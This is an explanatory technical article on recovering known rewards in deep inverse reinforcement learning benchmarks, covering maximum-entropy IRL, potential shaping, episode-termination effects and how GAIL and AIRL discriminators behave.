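# Recovering known rewards from RL-trained experts in deep inverse reinforcement learning benchmarks

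## Inferring a reward from behavior, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behavior to infer the reward function that the agent is maximizing. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or move, higher for better. Deep IRL represents that function with a neural network, and its benchmarks usually rely on agents whose reward the experimenters already know. The experimenters write a reward function, called the *known reward* or ground-truth reward, and train an agent on it by reinforcement learning. They give recordings of this trained agent, the *expert*, to the IRL algorithm, then compare the algorithm's output, the *recovered reward*, with the known reward.

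Even a good algorithm with unlimited data often can't recover the known reward, because many reward functions lead to the same behavior. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless, but others matter a great deal once the environment changes.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. At every time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′. The *dynamics* specify the probability of each possible s′ given s and a. For a simulated walking robot, the state might consist of joint angles and speeds, the actions are motor commands, and the dynamics are the physics of the simulator. Each step also gives the agent a reward r, which may depend on s alone (a *state-only* reward), on s and a, or on s, a and s′. Much of the trouble with recovered rewards comes from the choice among these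 three forms.

The *return* is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now. A *policy* π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. Three quantities then describe how well a policy does:

- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward.
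- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual choice. Under an optimal policy the best action has advantage 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

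Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a state with a low immediate reward can still have a high value, because it usually leads to states with high rewards.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return by trial and error, without knowing the dynamics in advance. It needs a reward function, which can be hard to write even for a simple task. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of inserting a peg into a hole from camera images. Imitation learning avoids this problem by learning from demonstrations, which are recordings of the states an expert visited and the actions it took there. The most direct method, behavior cloning, uses the recordings as labeled examples to train a network to predict the action from the state.

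IRL infers a reward from the expert's behavior instead of copying its actions directly, in the hope that the reward will still apply in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference as learning "why" an expert behaves as it does rather than "how" it solves a task. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behavior cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. An IRL algorithm might instead find that the expert favors roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and a new agent can apply that preference to streets that appear in no demonstration.

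### The maximum-entropy expert

To get from behavior to reward, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the expert turns reward into behavior. "The expert always takes the best action" is too brittle, since a single slip in the recordings can rule out every reward function of any interest. Most current methods use a softer assumption from Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework. The expert maximizes the expected sum of

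γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where H is the entropy of the policy in that state: zero if the policy always picks the same action, largest if it picks all actions equally often. So the expert earns a bonus for randomness, and a policy that maximizes this sum is an *entropy-regularized policy*. It has a simple form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Q here is the soft Q-value, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. It satisfies Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) replaces the ordinary maximum over actions. An action whose soft Q-value is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and every action has a nonzero probability.

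The main reason for the assumption is that it treats poor actions as random mistakes, so, as Gleave and Toyer explain, any set of demonstrations has some probability under the model. This matters for human demonstrations because people often act suboptimally in complex tasks. The assumption also turns IRL into the statistical problem of finding the reward parameters that make the recorded behavior most likely. Gradient methods can do this whether the reward is a neural network or a linear formula. Each reward function also predicts exactly one policy, whereas several policies can be equally optimal for the same reward if we assume only that the demonstrator is optimal.

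Economists reached the same formula through dynamic discrete choice models, which assume that a person always picks the option with the highest payoff, where each payoff includes a random shock that only the person sees. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that with a standard choice of shock distribution the two models give identical action probabilities, so they cannot be distinguished by observing behavior.

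Taking the logarithm of the policy gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the soft advantage. We can therefore estimate advantages directly by counting how often the expert takes each action in a state. But we cannot tell from the counts alone how much of an advantage comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states the action leads to.

### What the demonstrations leave open

If we assume only that the expert is optimal, a very wide range of rewards fits its behavior. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes every policy optimal. The maximum-entropy assumption rules out the zero reward, because an agent with zero reward and an entropy bonus would act uniformly at random, and a competent expert does not. Other ambiguities are harder to remove.

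Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. As Gleave and Toyer note, it does change the behavior of an entropy-regularized expert, because larger rewards outweigh the entropy bonus and make the policy less random. In a one-off choice, doubling the rewards squares the odds between two actions. But the scale can be inferred from behavior only if the size of the entropy bonus is known. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behavior, points out that rescaling the reward and the noise level together fits the data equally well.

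In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every policy's return. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that the constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, a large enough positive constant gives the agent a higher return for taking longer to get there.

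The ambiguity that matters most for IRL first came up as a practical question about reinforcement learning. Engineers often add bonus rewards to guide an agent toward its goal, but the bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back earn a net point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported the same problem in a real experiment. Their agent, rewarded for driving toward the goal but not penalized for driving away, rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

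Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a *potential*, to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition. This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road still pay 3 for a step forward, but a step back now costs 3, and the loop earns nothing extra.

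The proof is mostly a matter of writing out the sum. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. (Without discounting, the potential of the final state has to be zero for this to work.) The entropy bonus doesn't affect this result. Gleave and Toyer show that shaping lowers the soft Q-values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), which cancels in the formula for the action probabilities.

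Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that is guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior. In an environment with fixed dynamics, two rewards that depend on state and action give an entropy-regularized expert the same policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states, so more demonstrations don't help distinguish them. Kang traces this sharper result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can be anything on transitions the expert never makes.

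### Two doors

An environment with three rooms shows why shaping can be a problem even if it never changes the optimal policy. The expert has no entropy bonus and always takes the best action. From room X, the action "right" leads to room G and the action "left" leads to room B. An agent that enters G or B stays there permanently. The true reward is 1 for every step spent in G and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9.

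Staying in G forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V(G) = 10, and V(B) = 0. The reward in X is 0, and the expert goes right because that leads to G one step later, so V(X) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The advantage at X is 9 − 9 = 0 for right and 0 − 9 = −9 for left. All advantages in G and B are 0.

Suppose an IRL algorithm outputs the advantage as its recovered reward. This is a legitimate answer because the advantage here is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the value function V as the potential. The advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for the step right and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for the step left. A new agent trained on this reward gets 0 for going right and −9 for going left, so it goes right, as the expert did.

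Then someone swaps the doors, so that right leads to B and left leads to G.

| Action at X | Advantage, used as the reward | True return, original doors | True return, swapped doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| left | −9 | 0 | 9 |

The advantage still gives 0 for moving right and −9 for moving left. An agent that trains on it in the new layout moves into B and stays there, for a true return of 0. An agent that trains on the state-only reward, 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, goes left and gets a true return of 9. No amount of watching the expert in the original layout could have distinguished the two rewards.

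Shaping causes this failure when the reward depends on the action and assumes the action's old destination. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make the same point with such a case in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that gives 0 for any move from X to G and −9 for any move from X to B, whatever the action, would still send the agent to G after the swap. Giving the reward network the next state as an extra input does not reliably solve this, because going right from X never led to B in training, so the data do not determine the network's output for that transition. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward because it judges each action by what was optimal in the training environment. They look for *disentangled* rewards, which also give the right optimal policy when the dynamics change.

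The two rooms also show an ambiguity that doesn't come from shaping. This expert never enters B, so any reward below 1 per step in B fits its behavior as well as the true reward of 0. If the algorithm infers 0.5, the error does no harm while G is open. But if G is closed and the agent must choose between B and a new room with a true reward of 0.2 per step, an agent that uses 0.5 for B will choose B and receive no reward.

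### Why the expert is a trained agent

Most people who want to infer rewards want to infer them from human behavior. Kang lists labor economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers who record expert pilots and drivers. None of them can observe the reward itself. A researcher can check whether a recovered reward predicts the physicians' later decisions, but the advantage in the two-door example would pass that kind of check perfectly until the doors moved. The researcher also can't simply ask people what their reward is, because IRL is most attractive for tasks whose reward people find hard to write down.

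Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, though, define an expert as an experienced agent, "human or otherwise", so a trained agent can serve as one. Fu and colleagues trained their experts by reinforcement learning on a ground-truth reward and hid that reward from the IRL algorithm. The recovered reward can then be compared with the true one, which is not possible with a human demonstrator because there is no known true reward. However, a trained agent may fit the maximum-entropy assumption better than a person does, so success with trained agents does not guarantee success with people.

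## How a benchmark with a known reward is built

Such a benchmark starts from a task whose reward function is already written in code. Most deep IRL algorithms use the expert's recordings and also interact with the environment, which returns only the next state, not the reward.

### From task to score

The whole process fits on a page of code. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the open-source library imitation, gives an example using CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The script loads a ready-made expert and records at least 60 episodes of its behavior. It then creates an untrained learner and an untrained reward network and trains both with AIRL, one of the two main algorithms in this field along with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Finally, it measures the learner's average score under the known reward over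 100 episodes and prints it next to the score from before training.

Papers follow the same steps but train their experts with different algorithms. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the CartPole expert was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the Ant expert in *f-IRL* (2020) was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). All three methods gradually adjust a neural-network policy toward higher returns. TRPO and PPO keep each adjustment small, while SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which brings its experts closer to the maximum-entropy model that IRL assumes.

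The amount of data varies too. Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations in their imitation tests, and *f-IRL* used 16 for a four-legged robot. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used only four and kept one time step in every 20, following the original GAIL experiments. They thinned the data to make the task harder, because behavior cloning does about as well as GAIL with complete recordings. GAIL can learn most of the standard robot tasks from about 200 recorded steps, but it may need up to 25 million steps of interaction with the environment, which is feasible in a simulator but not on most real robots.

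Small details of implementation can change the results a lot, and a badly implemented baseline makes a new algorithm look better than it is. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, therefore offer tested versions of seven algorithms with a common interface:

- three IRL algorithms: AIRL, a maximum causal entropy method for small environments, and a simple baseline that estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each region;
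- three imitation algorithms: GAIL, behavior cloning and DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in states that the learner reaches;
- one algorithm that infers a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behavior.

GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code in the library and differ only in the discriminator, the classifier that distinguishes expert behavior from the learner's. A difference in their scores is therefore more likely to come from the algorithms than from incidental implementation details.

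With the known reward in hand, experimenters can run four tests:

- An *imitation test* takes the policy that the algorithm trained along the way and adds up the known reward it collects. A low score means that the algorithm failed to reproduce the expert's behavior. A high score is weak evidence about the recovered reward, because behavior cloning can get one without learning any reward.
- A *direct comparison* measures how far the recovered reward is from the known reward on a chosen set of transitions. It needs no further training, but it can't detect errors on transitions outside that set.
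- A *retraining test* trains a new agent from scratch on the fixed recovered reward and scores it by the known reward. It detects rewards that work only for the policy that trained together with them.
- A *transfer test* does the same in an environment with different dynamics. It detects rewards that depend on the old dynamics.

The advantage in the two-door example would pass an imitation test and a retraining test but fail a transfer test with the doors swapped.

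### The reward of a hopping robot

Many benchmark tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One of them, Hopper, is a torso on a single leg with three motors. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation of the version in a widely used collection of environments, gives the reward for each step as

r = 1 + Δx/Δt − 0.001 ‖a‖².

The 1 is a survival bonus, which the hopper receives as long as it stays upright. Δx is the distance the torso moves forward during the step and Δt is 0.008 seconds, so the second term is the forward speed. The last term is the control cost, where a is the list of three motor commands, each between −1 and 1, and ‖a‖² is the sum of their squares. A hopper that moves at 2 meters per second with all motors at half strength gets 1 + 2 − 0.00075, or just under 3.

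This reward depends on the state, action and next state, because the control cost depends on the action and the speed term depends on the torso's position before and after the step. A state-only reward therefore can't match it exactly. The mismatch is tiny in Hopper, where the control cost never exceeds 0.003 per step, but it can be large in other environments. Gymnasium's *Ant* describes a four-legged robot with eight motors and a control-cost weight of 0.5, so the control cost can reach 4 per step, four times the survival bonus. Ant also has a small penalty for strong contact forces.

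The formula also depends on the torso's horizontal position, which the IRL algorithm normally doesn't get. Hopper's observations leave it out by default, which encourages policies that behave the same wherever the robot is. They do include the torso's speed, so a reward network can approximate the second term, but it can't compute Δx exactly.

Two papers that report results on "Ant" may use different known rewards. The contact penalty was optional in version 4 of the environment but is always included in version 5. Version 5 also fixed a bug that gave the survival bonus on steps when the robot was no longer healthy.

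### PointMaze and the disabled Ant

Hopper and the standard Ant each have one set of dynamics, so they can't be used on their own to test whether a learned reward transfers. Fu and colleagues built two tasks, each with one environment for learning the reward and another for testing it.

In PointMaze, the agent is a point that moves across a flat surface toward a goal, with a wall in the way. It has to go around the wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. A policy that copies the expert's route runs into the wall, and so does a new agent trained on a reward that favors that route. A reward for reaching the goal would still work in the test.

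The other pair uses a modified Ant that learns to run forward on four healthy legs. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) explains that the simulator's gear ratio, which converts motor commands into torque, drops from 150 to 1 in the disabled joints. The agent still sends eight commands, so the old policy runs without an error, but the old gait no longer moves the robot. The healthy Ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration shows.

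The task's goal stays the same within each pair, so a well-recovered reward should need no new demonstrations. Still, each pair tests one change that the experimenters picked, so success with a moved wall or two weak legs doesn't show that a reward is disentangled for other changes. The Ant scores are also hard to compare with scores from other papers because the robot differs from the standard one even with all its legs working.

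### How the end of an episode reveals the reward

A standard Hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than about 11 degrees. This rule gives the learner access to its designer's knowledge that the hopper shouldn't fall. Because an agent collects no reward after an episode ends, a constant reward of 1 per step is enough to teach the hopper to stay up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant reward of −1 per step teaches the car to get there quickly. According to the documentation for the imitation library, an algorithm can solve such tasks by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward.

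Some algorithms don't even have to learn the bit, because their formula fixes the sign in advance. Adversarial imitation trains a discriminator to estimate the probability D that a transition came from the expert, and then rewards the learner for transitions with a high D. There are three common ways to turn D into a reward (with natural logarithms):

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
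|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D), the AIRL form | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three rise with D, but they aren't interchangeable, because the sign of the reward also affects what the learner does. If the reward is always positive, the learner gains from every extra step, however unlike the expert it behaves, and if the reward is always negative, the learner can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

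Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent can perform using only the sign of the reward. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every transition and trained a Hopper agent on the resulting constant reward of −log(1 − 0.5). Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavior cloning achieved. A hopper that stays upright for 1,000 steps without moving forward would earn about the same from the survival bonus. A reported score of a third of the expert's on this task could therefore be due to the reward's sign alone.

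The same formula does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal, in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, which gives D = 2/3. The move back never occurs in the demonstrations, so its D is 0. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

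- expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78;
- route with the loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44.

So the learner earns more reward by looping than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator correctly gives the backward step no reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward, the arm failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, which here came from people wearing virtual-reality headsets.

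AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but this doesn't avoid the problem entirely. An untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low at first and most rewards are negative. The learner may then get its best return by ending the episode early, for example by falling over, before it has learned anything about the expert's gait.

According to Kostrikov and colleagues, these failures have a common cause: the algorithms implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends. Their remedy is to add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is r_end, the return from the last real step T becomes

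r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_end / (1 − γ).

An expert that reaches its goal quickly spends the rest of its time in the absorbing state, so the discriminator classifies that state as expert behavior and the learner is rewarded for finishing. If the expert never falls and the learner often does, the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the learner, and the reward for that state drops. With the absorbing state rewarded this way, a robot arm quickly learned to imitate human demonstrations.

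The remedy removes the bias toward long or short episodes, but the imitation documentation warns that the end of the episode still reveals information about the task. Every algorithm can now exploit that information equally well, which makes comparisons between them fairer. A high score still doesn't show that an algorithm could have learned from the demonstrations alone that falling is bad.

### Fixed episode lengths

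A more thorough solution is to make every episode equally long. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of environments that does this. Some are small diagnostic tasks that each test one ability, and others are "renovated" versions of common benchmarks without the side channels that reveal the reward. In the seals Hopper, the episode continues until time runs out even if the hopper falls. A constant reward then adds up to the same total for every policy, so the agent would learn nothing from the untrained discriminator in the Hopper experiment.

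In the seals environments, the observation also contains everything needed to compute the reward. For the MuJoCo robots, it includes the position, so a reward network with access to s and s′ can calculate how far the robot has moved. The cleanup of the Atari games is less complete. They have constant episode lengths, but seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* notes that most still show the score on the screen.

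Fixed-length episodes slow training because the learner keeps practicing in situations where it has already failed, such as lying on the ground. Even so, the imitation library raises an error by default when GAIL, AIRL or the comparison-based algorithm is trained on episodes of different lengths. Behavior cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single transitions and can't exploit the ending. The documentation allows exceptions when the rule for ending an episode is trivial compared with the task. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the rule reveals very little about how to solve the cube.

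Episodes in Half-Cheetah (a running robot) and Swimmer never ended early, so older results on them don't have this problem. Older scores on Hopper, Walker and Ant are more suspect unless the experimenters turned off early endings.

### What "known" means

The experimenters know the reward function that the expert trained on, but the expert's behavior may not be the best possible under it, since reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum. In the Half-Cheetah test by Fu and colleagues, the policy that AIRL trained scored 1,840 and its expert 1,811, a gap small enough to be chance. The benchmarks of Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues contain a clearer case, again on Half-Cheetah. A policy trained with DAgger to imitate the expert scored 4,172 and the expert scored 3,465, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, so the expert wasn't optimal. A reward function that explained all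 of this expert's habits, including its mistakes, would have to differ from the known reward.

One Half-Cheetah expert scores almost twice as high as the other, so "expert-level" performance can mean quite different things in different papers.

An expert may also have trained on the known reward r plus an entropy bonus with weight α. Rescaling the reward and the bonus together leaves behavior unchanged, so an IRL algorithm that assumes a weight of 1 will recover r/α even if it works perfectly. At α = 0.1, that is ten times the known reward. Fu and colleagues report a weight of 0.1 for Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah and 1.0 for PointMaze "across all methods", with no separate figure for the expert. Recovering the reward at a different scale is harmless if the final score ignores scale. But as α goes to zero, the policy stops making random choices and the reward that would explain it grows without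 limit.

Randomness also matters when the experimenters record the demonstrations. A policy for a simulated robot typically outputs an average command for each motor and an amount of random variation around it. The experimenters can include the variation or record only the averages. Leaving it out usually gives cleaner movement but removes information about how strongly the policy favors some commands over others. Experimenters face the same choice when scoring the trained learners, which Kostrikov and colleagues ran without the variation.

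According to the imitation documentation, AIRL's "expert policy must be stochastic". This follows from a result by Fu and colleagues that, if training succeeds, the function inside AIRL's discriminator equals log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In a task with a few discrete actions, an expert that always makes the same choice gives every other action a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, which no finite reward can match.

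Adding noise to the recordings satisfies this requirement, but the expert may still not fit the maximum-entropy model. In that model, the expert makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses. A robot policy trained without an entropy bonus may only have exploration noise left over from training, and the amount of noise in a given state need not reflect how much reward a mistake there would lose.

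## How GAIL and AIRL learn from demonstrations

GAIL and AIRL both train a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, while the learner (the *generator policy*) changes its behavior to make the two harder to distinguish. If training succeeds, the learner behaves like the expert. GAIL's discriminator then gives the same output for everything, but AIRL's still contains a function that ranks the expert's options. Under strict assumptions, one part of that function is the known reward.

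### Imitation without a reward

Early IRL algorithms had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjusted the reward, which made them too slow for large tasks. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the goal is only to copy the expert. To avoid learning one, they worked out which policy results from running IRL and then training an agent on the reward it returns.

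A policy's *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a) is how often it visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. Two agents with the same occupancy measure follow the same policy. Ho and Ermon proved that if IRL puts no limits on the reward function, an agent trained on the reward it recovers has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. IRL followed by this training is therefore equivalent to finding the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of this problem. The algorithm raises the reward of pairs that the learner visits too rarely and lowers the reward of pairs that it visits too often, until its visit rates match the expert's.

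So an algorithm that matches the visit rates directly can skip the reward. Exact matching is a bad target in practice, because a few demonstrations cover only a tiny part of a large environment, and a learner that matched them exactly could never enter a state missing from the recordings. GAIL therefore minimizes a smoother measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate from samples. The loop has three steps:

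1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator D so that it gives higher outputs for pairs from the demonstrations and lower outputs for pairs from the learner.
3. Turn D into a reward for each recorded pair and improve the policy on that reward with one TRPO step, optionally with an entropy bonus. Then go back to step 1.

Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that their discriminator D outputs high values for the learner and low values for the expert, and the policy minimizes log D as a cost. If D is instead the probability that a pair came from the expert, the same rule gives the learner a reward of −log(1 − D), the always-positive form that keeps a hopper upright without demonstrations.

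### The best possible discriminator

For a fixed policy, we can calculate the discriminator that GAIL is trying to learn. Write ρ_E for the expert's visit rate at some pair and ρ_π for the learner's. The discriminator's score at that pair is

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), which is zero at

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

If the expert spends 0.3 of its time on a pair and the learner spends 0.1, then D = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In a batch with equal numbers of expert and learner samples, three of every four copies of this pair would come from the expert.

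Here is what happens to the same pair as the learner visits it more often:

| Expert's rate | Learner's rate | D | GAIL reward, −log(1 − D) | Log-odds, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.69 |

The known reward of this pair is the same in every row, but the learner's reward falls from 1.39 to 0.41. D depends only on the ratio of the two visit rates. If the learner visits two pairs at a third of the expert's rate, both get the same D, even if the expert visits one often for its high known reward and merely passes through the other on the way there. This makes D a good training signal, since it always pushes the learner toward whatever it is doing too little of. It also means that D measures a gap between the expert and the learner, which disappears as the learner improves.

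Once the learner matches the expert, D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every state-action pair. A new agent trained on this frozen discriminator in fixed-length episodes would get the same return whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from. This is why Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Kang points out more generally that the discriminator's log-odds equal log(ρ_E/ρ_π) even before the learner matches the expert, and that this ratio doesn't determine a reward without further assumptions.

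Real training rarely ends in a perfect match between learner and expert, so a GAIL discriminator may keep some information about the task. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, looked for this information in a robotic version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. Their expert had trained with PPO on a known reward that included a bonus for keeping the peg near the ball. They took transitions from the expert, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and found that the discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, in perfect agreement with the bonus. However, the output only varied between 0.50 and 0.52, and the learner did not follow this signal, instead drifting to the center of the board and playing passively.

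The discriminator hadn't converged, because the learner was still far from matching the expert. Sohm and colleagues point out that the two agents used different action scales. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the learner's were at the maximum of 1.0 on 99.65 percent of steps. A good classifier should have been able to tell the agents apart from that alone, but this one was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time. An output near 0.5 can therefore result from a weak discriminator rather than a good learner. The ranking by distance isn't strong evidence of a recovered reward either, because an expert rewarded only for goals would also have to stay near the ball.

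### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL keeps GAIL's loop but gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a neural network, and π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a in state s. The algorithm takes π(a|s) directly from the policy, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn it. D is above 0.5 whenever exp f is larger than π(a|s).

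The formula comes from a model of whole trajectories. The model assumes that the probability of an expert trajectory is proportional to the probability of its state changes under the dynamics, multiplied by exp(Σ f), with the sum over all steps. The probability of a learner trajectory is the same dynamics term multiplied by the learner's action probabilities. The dynamics term cancels in the ratio of the two, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment. The log of the ratio is the sum of f − log π over all steps, plus a constant.

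In 2016, Finn and others proposed a discriminator that classifies complete trajectories on this basis. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal, so they applied the formula to one step at a time. Kang notes that the one-step version doesn't follow exactly from the trajectory version, since a true classifier for single transitions would have to account for every history that could lead to the same transition. The one-step version is justified because it gives the right updates. Fu and colleagues show that, without discounting, the discriminator's gradient has the same form as that of maximum causal entropy IRL, with f as the reward.

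The policy's update is easier to check. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the denominators cancel and the log-odds are

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

AIRL uses f − log π as the learner's reward. The average of −log π over the learner's actions is the entropy of its policy, so the learner maximizes the sum of f plus an entropy bonus. This is the maximum-entropy problem that IRL assumes the expert was solving, with f in place of the known reward.

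If training succeeds, the learner's policy becomes the expert's policy π_E and D becomes 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But D = 0.5 now requires exp f = π_E(a|s), which gives

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

So f converges to the expert's soft advantage. The learner's reward, f − log π, still goes to zero everywhere, but f does not become constant, because the formula has a separate term for the learner's probabilities.

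A state with two actions shows the difference. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25, and both agents visit the state equally often.

| | Learner goes left half the time | Learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| D for left | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D for right | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Learner's reward for left, f − log π | 0.41 | 0 |
| Learner's reward for right, f − log π | −0.69 | 0 |
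| f for left | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| f for right | −1.39 | −1.39 |

The discriminator's output and the learner's reward both change as the learner improves, while f stays the same. An agent trained from scratch on f with the usual entropy bonus would learn to go left three times as often as right.

This example is a little too neat because it assumes that the agents visit the state equally often. If we put the formula for the best possible D into AIRL's discriminator and solve for f, we get

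f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)),

where ρ(s) is how often an agent visits state s at all. The second term adds to f in states that the learner visits too rarely and subtracts from it in states that the learner visits too often. It disappears only when the visit rates agree. If training stops early, f therefore still reflects the learner's remaining mistakes, and an experimenter who takes f as the recovered reward gets those mistakes along with it.

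Fu and colleagues noticed a related problem with training the discriminator only on samples from the latest policy. The discriminator can lose what it learned about earlier policies, and the final reward then works only for behavior close to the final policy. To reduce this, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

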